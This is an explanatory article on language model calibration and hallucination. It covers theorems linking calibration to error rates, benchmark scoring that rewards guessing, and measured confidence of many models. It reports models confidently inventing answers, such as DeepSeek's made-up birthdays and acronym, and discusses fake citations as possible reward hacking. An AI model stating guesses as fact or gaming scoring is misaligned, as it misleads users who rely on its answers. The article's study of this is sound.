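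Raising the probability of the most common answer would lower the loss here, so the theory has to explain why training doesn't do this. To do so, the model would have to favour the openings that lead to 72. But before working through the problem, it usually can't tell that the answer will be 72, or which first sentence is more likely to lead to a mistake. Chain of thought is useful because it lets the model reach an answer it couldn't have given at once, which is also why the model can't make this adjustment in advance.

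Mathematics itself isn't the obstacle. When base models had to answer the same kinds of problem immediately, they were well calibrated.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this explanation by training a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, for each of five Qwen2.5 base models. An adapter adds a relatively small number of trainable parameters to a network and leaves the original ones unchanged. Each adapter saw a GSM8K question and learned to predict the final answers that its own base model had given in 50 runs, without writing any reasoning. It had to match the model's answers whether or not they were right. On questions held back from training, the researchers measured how far its predictions were from the model's actual answer distribution:

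gap = average of −ln P(answer given by the base model) − entropy of the base model's answers

The entropy measures how spread out the answers are, and it is the lowest value the first term can reach. So a gap of zero means the adapter predicts the distribution perfectly.

Five models, each tested with three styles of reply, gave 15 results. The base model was well calibrated where the gap was small. The large gaps and large calibration errors occurred with chain of thought, as the theory predicts, and also in the smallest model when it answered in sentences.

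This is encouraging, but it rests on only 15 results from one family of models and one set of questions. Chain of thought might also make answers harder to predict and separately harm calibration for some other reason. The smallest model's result is more informative because that model had trouble predicting its own answers and was poorly calibrated even without chain of thought. If the relationship holds more widely, researchers could estimate whether a base model is calibrated on a set of questions without knowing the correct answers.

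Leading assistants of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, combine post-training with always-on reasoning. The theory gives no reason to expect their repeated answers to be calibrated, so their calibration has to be measured for each model and type of question.

### Longer texts

Good calibration on short answers doesn't extend to long passages. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares a model's average −ln *p* per token on two kinds of text. The average over text the model writes measures its uncertainty as it writes, and the average over human text is the ordinary training loss. If the model's uncertainty is calibrated, the two should be equal.

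The researchers tested base models with up to about 70 billion parameters on Wikipedia passages, stories and computer programs, letting them write up to 1,024 tokens. The models' uncertainty grew as the text went on and rose well above the loss on human text. When a model writes, it continues its own text rather than the real text it always continued in training. After it samples an unusual token, it is in a situation it rarely met in training, and its next choices become more erratic.

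Larger models were hardly better at this on Wikipedia passages and stories, though they improved on programs. At a rate of improvement typical for ordinary text, cutting the error to a tenth would take ten billion times as much training data. Post-training on instructions reduced the uncertainty, but it reduced it too much in the largest models, and it also raised the loss on human text. A base model could therefore be well calibrated about a composer's year of birth and still drift when it writes a biography.

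### What one reply leaves out

Semantic confidence is a property of the answer distribution, and a user can estimate it only by asking the question many times. If the true confidence is 70%, an estimate from 50 replies will typically fall between about 64% and 76%. A single reply always gives the most common answer a share of 100%, whatever the true confidence is.

The estimate also depends on the sampling temperature. A low temperature concentrates a model's replies on one answer, which can make a calibrated model look overconfident. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) criticise the common practice of fixing the temperature by a rule of thumb. They note that earlier research mostly examined whether uncertainty measures separate right answers from wrong ones and neglected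 calibration.

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) warns that sorting the replies can introduce errors too. The program will underestimate the model's confidence if it treats "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" as different answers, and overestimate that confidence if it merges two answers that really are different.

Semantic confidence can be higher than the chance that a single reply is right, even when it is perfectly calibrated. If a calibrated model divides its replies 70% to 30% between the two possible answers to a question, the most common answer is right 70% of the time, but a reply drawn at random is right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, because the model sometimes gives the less likely answer. With more than two answers, the chance that a random reply is right also depends on how the remaining probability is divided. Nakkiran and colleagues show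 only that the share of the largest group is calibrated, and they consider calibration of the whole answer distribution too strong to expect.

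## Why a calibrated model still gives confident false answers

A base model that can't answer a question can stay calibrated by spreading its probability over many answers, but the user receives only one of them. Suppose someone asks for the birthday of a woman whose date of birth appears nowhere in the training text. Ignoring leap years and seasonal differences in births, the best the model can do is give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated, because over many such questions each date is right once in 365 times. But a reply such as "Her birthday is 15 June" is wrong 364 times out of 365, whichever date the decoder draws.

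A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact. The false birthday sounds confident because people who write about a birthday normally give a date without a probability, and the model has learned to write the same way. If the user asked for the birthday 50 times, the model would give about 47 different dates, and its low confidence would be obvious.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

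A good calibration score doesn't rule out confident false answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026) that a model could answer every question wrongly and still have a calibration error of zero, provided it attached 0% confidence to every answer. They also try to explain why models make false guesses and why later training doesn't remove them.

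### From writing answers to judging them

A model can avoid all errors by always replying "I don't know" or by reproducing the exact distribution of an error-free body of text. To show that a realistic model will make errors, Kalai and colleagues compare writing an answer with judging whether a given answer is valid. They prove that a calibrated model that is bad at judging answers must also be bad at writing valid ones.

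Their judging test contains equal numbers of valid answers, drawn from the training text, and errors, picked at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can take the test. It accepts an answer if it gives that answer a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and otherwise rejects it. The theorem is

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

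The error rate is the share of the model's output that is wrong, the misclassification rate is the share of test items it labels incorrectly, and |V| is the number of valid answers. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model writes answers above the cutoff and how often those answers occur in the training text.

The proof deals separately with accepted errors and rejected valid answers. Each plausible error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. The model accepts an error only if its probability of writing that error is above 1/|E|, more than twice the error's share of the test. So accepted errors add at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.

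Valid answers make up half the test, so the share of the training text below the cutoff is twice the share of test items that are valid but wrongly rejected. A calibrated model writes answers from below the cutoff about as often as the text contains them, to within δ. Few of these answers can be valid, and the rest must be errors, because there are only |V| valid answers and those below the cutoff each have a probability of at most 1/|E|.

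For the unlisted birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and one right one, so the cutoff is 1/364. The model gives every date a probability of 1/365, just below the cutoff, and therefore rejects them all, including the right one, which gives a misclassification rate of 1/2. No date is above the cutoff, so δ is zero, and the theorem's lower bound on the error rate is 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

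The two correction terms, |V|/|E| and δ, are often small. |V|/|E| is small whenever a question has far more wrong answers than right ones. Training keeps δ small for much the same reason that it calibrates a base model's answer distribution. But δ measures miscalibration at only one cutoff, so a small δ is a weaker condition than a small expected calibration error.

On questions like this, a model can avoid errors only if δ is large. Suppose the training text answers such questions with a date 80% of the time and with "I don't know" the other 20%. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it gives that answer five times as often as it appears in the text, so its δ is 0.8. Adding more "I don't know" answers to the training text wouldn't solve the problem, because a calibrated model would match their proportion and still guess the rest of the time. A large δ doesn't guarantee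 true answers either, since a model that answers "1 January" to every such question also has one and is nearly always wrong.

The proof applies to any system that learns to match the distribution of a body of text, whether or not it produces text one token at a time.

### Facts seen once in training

How often a base model has to guess depends on how many facts its training text left out. A method devised by Alan Turing can estimate that number from the training text alone, and Kalai and Vempala (2023) applied the method to language models in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

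Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of someone's birthday. If we removed one statement at random, there would be a 20% chance that the remaining text didn't mention that person's birthday. A new statement from the same sources is in much the same position as the one we removed, so about 20% of new statements will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen.

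The model can only guess the birthdays of people the text left out, and with 364 wrong dates to choose from, it will nearly always be wrong. We should therefore expect it to get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The model may well have memorised the birthdays of people mentioned once, but the number of such people indicates how many others the text left out.

The exact version of this result in Kalai and colleagues' *Nature* article has correction terms as well. With a probability of at least 99%,

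error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where *N* is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples, the second term is about half a percentage point and the third about one and a half, so the guaranteed error rate is 18% rather than 20%, less any miscalibration. With a million examples, the third term is nearly 12 points, and the guarantee falls to about 8%.

The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* shows that the bound can't be much higher. It describes a perfectly calibrated model that memorises every fact it has seen, abstains as often as the training text does, and otherwise guesses evenly among the possible answers, as in the birthday example at the start. If 20% of the facts are seen only once, its error rate is at most 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%, plus a small allowance for chance.

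The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact has only one wording, and that people ask about the same mix of subjects as the text covers. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors if the text contains mistakes or a fact has several wordings. A different mix of questions could raise or lower the error rate, which will be below 20% for users who ask mostly about celebrities and above 20% for those who ask about their neighbours.

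The theorem also assumes that the right answers are random, so nothing else in the text helps predict them. This is a reasonable assumption for a person's birthday, but less so for their birth year, which other details can narrow down, as with the invented composer Halvard Brennstad.

Kalai and Vempala's earlier theorem covers a model that only writes statements, with no questions to answer and no option to abstain. One such statement might be that a particular person ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. People do write sentences like this, so a good predictor has to give many of them some probability, but nearly all of them would be false if a model made them up. If half of such statements appear only once in the training text, a calibrated model should make up about half of the ones it writes.

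*Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, notes that this earlier work oddly defines a fact as anything that the source of the training documents could produce. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate if it wrote a true sentence that Wikipedia lacks. The *Nature* version avoids this problem by allowing any set of statements to count as errors, as long as none of them appears in the training text.

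For facts that appear many times, such as Einstein's birthday or the capitals of countries, the share seen only once is close to zero, so the theorem doesn't predict errors. Models rarely get these facts wrong. But they are known for inventing references to books and articles, even though most publications appear in many places, including publication lists and other people's bibliographies. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a network stores titles less reliably than a database. Their 2025 preprint has a clearer case of a model poorly suited to its task. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word as the tokens "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and found one D.

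Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how a model's rate of false statements relates to the share of facts it saw only once in training. They trained very simple models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on 10,000 facts about films. A typical false statement would be that Christopher Nolan directed *Dune: Part Two*. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. The error rate can be lower than the share of facts seen once because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

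They then deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This reduced false statements by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. In tests with fine-tuned language models and short biographies, the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight set-ups. The experiments were small and artificial, but they support the theory's least intuitive prediction, that worse calibration can go with fewer false statements.

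### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Post-training reduces hallucinations, and in principle it could teach a model to abstain whenever it would otherwise guess. But when Kalai and colleagues asked three popular assistants in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for, all three gave specific wrong answers. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes confident false answers to the tests developers use to choose between models and between training methods. These tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a guess never scores worse than abstaining. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has an expected score of 1/365. Students fill in every blank on an exam for the same reason when wrong answers aren't penalized.

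A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose a right answer scores 1, abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. If an answer has a probability *q* of being right, its expected score is

q − (1 − q)L

For a guess with a 60% chance of being right and no penalty, the expected score is 0.6. With a penalty of 3, it is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and the model should abstain. Answering is worthwhile when the expected score is above zero, which means that q(1 + L) > L, or

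q > L/(1 + L)

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if confidence is above | Expected score of a 60% guess | Expected score of a random birthday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | −0.99 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | −2.99 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −8.97 |

Giving partial credit for abstaining has the same effect. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns 0, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right, just as with a penalty of 3.

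Penalties like these are an old idea, and several national exams have used them. But of the ten well-known language model tests that Kalai and colleagues looked at, nine marked answers simply as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, has an AI grader score replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions could still lead the grader to score an "I don't know", which doesn't help the user, below a fair reply that contains factual errors.

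Two older OpenAI models show how much the marking matters. On SimpleQA, the set of hard factual questions, they did as follows:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

The o4-mini model has the higher accuracy, although it made nearly four times as many errors. Deducting just a twelfth of a point per error would have reversed the ranking. SimpleQA was not meant to be scored on accuracy alone. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, describes ideal behaviour as answering as many questions correctly as possible while not attempting those on which the model isn't confident.

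When GPT-5 mini was told that only right answers would earn credit, it abstained on 1.5% of the questions. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instructions, while its error rate rose to 76.7%. The share of questions it answered rose by about 62 percentage points, but the share it got right rose by only about 6. If its answers to the questions it had already been answering stayed much the same, fewer than one in ten of the extra guesses was correct, so it had been right to abstain on most of those questions.

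### A consistency check that costs marks

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether ordinary marking would discourage developers from adopting a method that reduces hallucinations. They used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four leading models of the time: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

The method was a consistency check. The model answers the question twice, then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the user gets the first answer, and if not, the reply is "I don't know". For an unlisted birthday, two random dates match only once in 365 times, so the model would nearly always abstain. The check can't catch an error that the model makes both times.

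Sampling a model twice and abstaining when the answers differ removes right answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose a model asked for Australia's capital answers "Canberra" 60% of the time and "Sydney" 40% of the time. Both answers will be Canberra 36% of the time and Sydney 16% of the time, and the model will abstain the remaining 48%. Wrong answers fall from 40% to 16%, but right answers also fall, from 60% to 36%.

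The experiment compared hidden marking, in which the prompt contained only the question, with stated marking, in which the prompt also explained how much credit an abstention would earn. The average scores, without and then with the check, were:

| Model | Hidden, no penalty | Hidden, penalty 1 | Stated, no penalty | Stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
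| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, shown in the first column of scores, but raised every model's score when wrong answers carried a penalty of 1. Without the check, GPT-5 got 49% of the questions right, and its score of 0.05 with the penalty means that it got about 44% wrong. With the check, it got 42% right and about 14% wrong. Most users would probably accept losing 7 points of accuracy to avoid 30 points of errors, but this counts as a loss in an accuracy ranking.

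With stated marking, the check improved the scores even without a penalty, but only by one or two points. The result is also less impressive than it looks because the researchers had to change the method. The prompt now told the model always to answer, so they used the check to pick the better of the two answers rather than to decide when to abstain.

Stating the penalty changed the models' behaviour, but not enough. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score without the check rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the prompt stated the marking scheme, whereas adding the check without stating the scheme raised it to 0.28. The models abstained more when the stated penalty was raised to 3 and then 9. Without the check, though, all four scored below zero at both levels, which is worse than the zero they would have scored by replying "I don't know" to every question.

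A model that could accurately judge its chances of being right would answer only when the expected score was positive, so it would be very unlikely to get a negative score over thousands of questions. The negative scores therefore indicate overconfidence, at least on this test. The test may exaggerate the problem because it uses questions that older models got wrong, and newer models with similar training may be more overconfident on those than on ordinary questions. Many of the questions are also about facts like the arbitrary ones in the theory. In Google's cleaned-up version of the test, 22% of the answers are dates, 20% are people and 19% are numbers, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*.

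### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a test that penalises wrong guesses. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The current version, from October 2026, omits questions that had become too easy.

The test's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the penalty for an error is 1. Its hallucination rate measures what a model does when it fails to give a right answer:

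hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The gap between the two figures means that about 12% of its answers were wrong. It didn't attempt or got partly right the remaining 9% or so, so its hallucination rate, the share of questions it didn't get right that it answered wrongly, must be a little over half. But of the questions it answered either rightly or wrongly, it got about 87% right.

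Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, about 4% at certain settings, so they almost always abstain or give a partial answer when they would otherwise be wrong. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, is third at 8%. A low rate therefore doesn't indicate wide knowledge, since a model with little knowledge can also achieve it by abstaining.

A model's hallucination rate can rise even when the model improves. If Claude Fable 5.2 correctly answered an extra 1% of the questions, all of them ones it had previously left unanswered, its wrong answers would stay at 12% of the total but its hallucination rate would rise from about 57% to 60%. Comparing models by this rate alone is therefore a mistake. In a hypothetical comparison, one model gets 79% right and 12% wrong, and a more cautious one gets 40% right and 2% wrong. If a correct answer earns one point, the first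 model scores higher unless a wrong answer loses more than 3.9 points. The right penalty depends on the use, and 3.9 would be too high for a pub quiz but perhaps too low for questions about drug doses.

Scores have risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero. Anthropic's models led because they made fewer wrong guesses, while OpenAI's and xAI's did well mainly because of their accuracy. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that the highest accuracy was 57% and the lowest hallucination rate was 17%. The questions have changed since, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the change lowered most models' scores and can't explain the rise in accuracy.

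In *Why language models hallucinate*, an article for general readers, OpenAI argued that adding a few special tests isn't enough and that the main scoreboards should stop rewarding lucky guesses. One of these scoreboards has begun to do so. According to Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis's overall index gives 5% of its weight to avoiding hallucinations on this test and 10% to accuracy on it.

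### Base models, search and unstated penalties

Despite its title, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and Vempala warn that their theorem applies to models that match the distribution of their training text, and post-training can move a model away from that distribution. The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues describes a system that never hallucinates. It looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and answers "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem therefore explains where an assistant's tendency to make false statements about birthdays comes from, but it doesn't excuse those statements.

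Search can also spare a model from guessing among 365 dates, if the birthday is on a web page that the assistant finds and reads. Kalai and colleagues reply that some questions will remain unanswerable, such as a birthday that nobody has published, and that accuracy tests will still reward guessing on those. This is correct, but such questions may be a small share of those people really ask, and that share can't be derived from the theorem. A figure such as 20% applies to a base model that works from its training text alone.

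The SimpleQA experiment shows that accuracy scoring would penalize a useful method, but it doesn't show that this kind of scoring caused the models to guess. Similarly, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes, but don't separate them by experiment. The 2026 paper tries to separate them by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model has little relevant knowledge in either case, but only the questions about real things have a true answer.

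*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) mistakenly rejects the incentive explanation. It argues that a model never chooses between answering and abstaining because it only computes the next token, so rewards can affect the style of its output but can't stop it from hallucinating. But "I don't know" consists of tokens too, and training or instructions can make them more probable, whether or not we call abstaining a choice. GPT-5 mini abstained on 63% of the SimpleQA questions with no special instructions and on 1.5% when told to guess, which raised the number of false answers from about 900 to about 3,300.

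The proposal to state the marking scheme is harder to apply outside tests, because people who ask a chatbot a question almost never state a penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the right penalty depends on the situation, since a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. An assistant therefore has to infer the penalty from the question. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but they give no numbers. With that ranking alone, any confidence threshold for answering between 0% and 100% is defensible.

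An assistant could avoid the choice by giving its best guess and saying how likely that guess is to be right. Some developers now train models to do this accurately. The tests described here can't reward such a reply, because they sort every response into right, wrong or abstained. For an unlisted birthday, "15 June, but that's a pure guess" would normally count as a wrong answer, though it wouldn't mislead anyone.

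## How well repeated answers and stated confidence predict correctness

Three measures can help a user judge whether a model's answer is right: the probabilities of its tokens, the agreement among repeated answers, and the confidence the model states when asked. The model already computes token probabilities as it answers, but OpenAI no longer shows them for GPT-6 Astra. Agreement works with any model, but asking ten times costs about ten times as much, and a program then has to decide which answers mean the same thing. Stated confidence takes a few extra words in one reply, such as "Canberra, 70%", so it is the only one most people could get in an ordinary chat.

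### Token probabilities

Token probabilities are easiest to use in a lettered multiple-choice test, where the whole answer is one token. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024), Benjamin Plaut and colleagues tested 15 chat models this way. Post-training had left the models' probabilities consistently miscalibrated, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. But in models that did well on the questions, right answers tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones.

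For open questions, a program can estimate a model's confidence by averaging the probabilities of the answer's tokens. *Calibration Is Not Enough* compared this average with stated confidence on 11 models, most of them open models with 7 to 123 billion parameters. On the factual questions in PopQA, token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.84 and stated confidence 0.66. On the science questions in SciQ, the AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.64. Neither measure was well calibrated on PopQA, where the expected calibration error was 0.39 for token probabilities and 0.61 for stated confidence.

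Token probabilities become much less useful when the model reasons before it answers, because the final token then mostly repeats a conclusion already in the text. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* after committing to compare token probabilities with stated confidence, but they still reported the comparison for GPT-4o and two Llama models. Token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence and were usually slightly worse calibrated.

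### Agreement among repeated answers

Semantic confidence uses only the share of the most common answer. Semantic entropy uses the whole answer distribution:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(meaning) × ln P(meaning)

Semantic entropy is zero if every reply means the same thing and grows as the replies spread out. For the invented model that answers Canberra 60% of the time and Sydney 40%, it is 0.67. Counting the three wordings of Canberra as different answers would raise it to 1.25 and make the model look much less certain than it is. If the model can only guess a birthday, with all 365 dates equally likely, semantic entropy is ln 365, or 5.9.

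Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used a second model to group repeated answers by meaning, treating two as equivalent if each implied the other. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy, which is the entropy over these groups, predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for the entropy over wordings. The models tested are now old, but the method is still a standard baseline.

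Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors, where the model would give a different wrong answer on another try. Like a majority vote, it misses errors that the model repeats every time. If a model has learned only the outdated height of Mount Bartle Frere and is asked for it ten times, it will answer 1,622 metres each time, and its answers will have a semantic entropy of zero.

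Agreement among repeated answers also needs recalibrating for most assistants, because post-training often makes it too high. It may still be more informative than stated confidence, as it was for the small Qwen models that Ghosh and colleagues tested.

### Eleven models on six tests

Michael and colleagues ran one of the more careful tests of stated confidence. They preregistered it, publishing their plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to report only the analyses that turned out well. They tested five models that their developers market as reasoning models and six ordinary chat models, though the prompts for all but one of the tests asked every model to reason briefly first.

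In multiple-choice tests, the models had to give a probability for every option. On average, they gave 88% to the option they rated most likely, and that option was correct 79% of the time.

The gap of nine points hides large differences between tests. These are the results for two OpenAI models, the chat model GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3:

| Test | GPT-4o: right | GPT-4o: confidence | o3: right | o3: confidence |
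|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 97% | 92% | 98% | 83% |
| SAT (reading passages) | 93% | 79% | 98% | 76% |
| BoolQ (true or false) | 85% | 93% | 86% | 83% |
| LSAT (logic puzzles) | 36% | 86% | 97% | 82% |

GPT-4o was more confident on the logic puzzles, where it was usually wrong, than on the reading passages, where it was nearly always right. The o3 model was underconfident on all four tests. Its confidence stayed between 76% and 83%, so it also gave little indication of which tests the model did better on.

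In a fifth test, HaluEval, the models read answers to questions and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Close to half of the answers were deliberately false. Claude Sonnet 4's confidence averaged 96%, although only 52% of the answers were right. The average for o3 was 54%.

Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect, and since the 1970s they have observed that people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. The effect can arise without vanity or wishful thinking. For example, a forecaster who always states 75% confidence is underconfident by 20 points on an easy test where 95% of their answers are right, and overconfident by 35 points on a hard test where 40% are right. The same happens, to a lesser degree, whenever confidence follows difficulty only loosely.

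Because of the hard-easy effect, a calibration error is hard to interpret without knowing the model's accuracy. For example, when Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, launched in January 2025, the leading models answered fewer than one question in ten correctly, and all had calibration errors above 70 percentage points. If a model is right 5% of the time, an error that large almost certainly comes from overconfidence. The organisers had also discarded questions that leading models could answer, which selected for questions on which those models were confidently wrong.

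### A test with known chances

Comparisons between an easy test and a hard one are weak because the tests also differ in subject and format. Michael and colleagues therefore designed LifeEval to vary only the difficulty. One prompt, for example, describes an American man who has lived to at least 25. The model must estimate his age at death and give the probability that the estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

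The researchers didn't need to wait for anyone to die. US government life tables give the chance of dying at each age for men and women, so the chance that an estimate falls within the range is

chance = Σ (share who live to age i) × (share of those who then die at age i)

where the sum runs over every age in the range. Suppose 60% of the men who reach 25 live to 80, and 6% of those die at 80. That age then contributes 0.6 × 0.06, or 3.6%. A range of one year either way covers only three ages, so even the best estimate usually has a low chance of success. For a man who has already reached 80, a range of 20 years either way covers nearly every possibility.

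LifeEval has an advantage over ordinary tests, which measure only how often a model is right across a group of questions. Each LifeEval estimate has a known chance of being right, given the person's age and sex, which can be compared directly with the model's stated confidence.

The models' stated confidence rose as the questions got easier, but by less than their actual chance of being correct. On the hardest questions, with a range of one year, they stated an average confidence of 34.2%, and the actual chance was 9.6%. On the easiest, with a range of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the actual chance was 92.0%.

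| Average on LifeEval | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the estimate was right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with actual chance | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Rise in overconfidence per 10 points of difficulty | 1.7 points | 7.3 points |

The two groups gave almost equally good estimates, so the reasoning models' advantage was in judging how likely their estimates were to be correct. In the last row, difficulty is how far the best possible estimate falls short of certainty. A model whose confidence never changed would become about 10 points more overconfident for every 10 points of difficulty. Claude Haiku 3, a chat model from 2024, came very close to that rate. It stated about 80% confidence on average, almost regardless of whether the range was one year or twenty.

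Chat models stated a confidence that was a multiple of 5% in 91% of their replies, compared with 61% for reasoning models. People round the same way, and the models may have learned to do so from human writing.

Some of the models had probably memorised the life tables. Claude Sonnet 4, used as a judge, flagged strong signs of this in about 71% of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3. Memorisation may therefore partly explain these three models' low calibration errors. But the judge flagged only 3 of about 1,500 replies from the other two reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, and their calibration errors (0.040 and 0.063) were still lower than that of the best chat model, GPT-4o (0.085). The hard-easy effect also remained when the researchers kept only replies with no sign of memorisation.

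### Newer models

The 11 models date from 2024 and 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including several from early 2026, on 200 multiple-choice questions that the team wrote and kept private so that no model could have trained on them.

There were four kinds of question. Some asked for an exact calculation, some for the result of a physical action, such as turning over a mug with a marble in it, and some for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest asked for details that only someone who had been there could know, such as the colour of a kiosk on a certain street corner in Madrid on 1 April 2026. One person also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question.

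The main measure was the Brier score, for which lower is better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and states 25% confidence each time scores an average of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that, even though all of them were right more than half the time.

A more informative baseline for each model is a forecast that always gives the model's overall accuracy as its confidence. For a model that is right 76% of the time, that forecast would score 0.76 × 0.24, or 0.182.

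| | Right | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score for different reasons. Gemini answered more questions correctly, while Claude's confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were correct. The human tester's confidence was the best guide by this comparison, perhaps because someone who has just looked up an answer has a good idea of whether the search succeeded. One tester is too few to show how models compare with people in general.

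Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model from the same generation as Gemini 3.1 Pro, would have scored far better by saying 55% every time. Most of its stated confidence levels were either close to 25% or above 80%, and answers above 80% weren't much more likely to be right than the others. So newer models aren't always better calibrated. Good calibration on one test also doesn't guarantee it on another. Claude Sonnet 4 did well on LifeEval but slightly worse than a constant forecast on this test.

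More reasoning improved GPT-5's Brier score from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but the score was slightly worse at high effort, at 0.121. On the unanswerable questions, the better models usually stated 25% confidence, the expected accuracy of a blind guess, but they were correct more often than that.

Other measurements from 2026 also vary widely. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), models filled gaps in proofs and chose a confidence level. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.13, the lowest of the models tested. At the highest confidence level, GPT-5.2's confidence differed from its accuracy by less than one percentage point, and Gemini 3.1's differed by 12.

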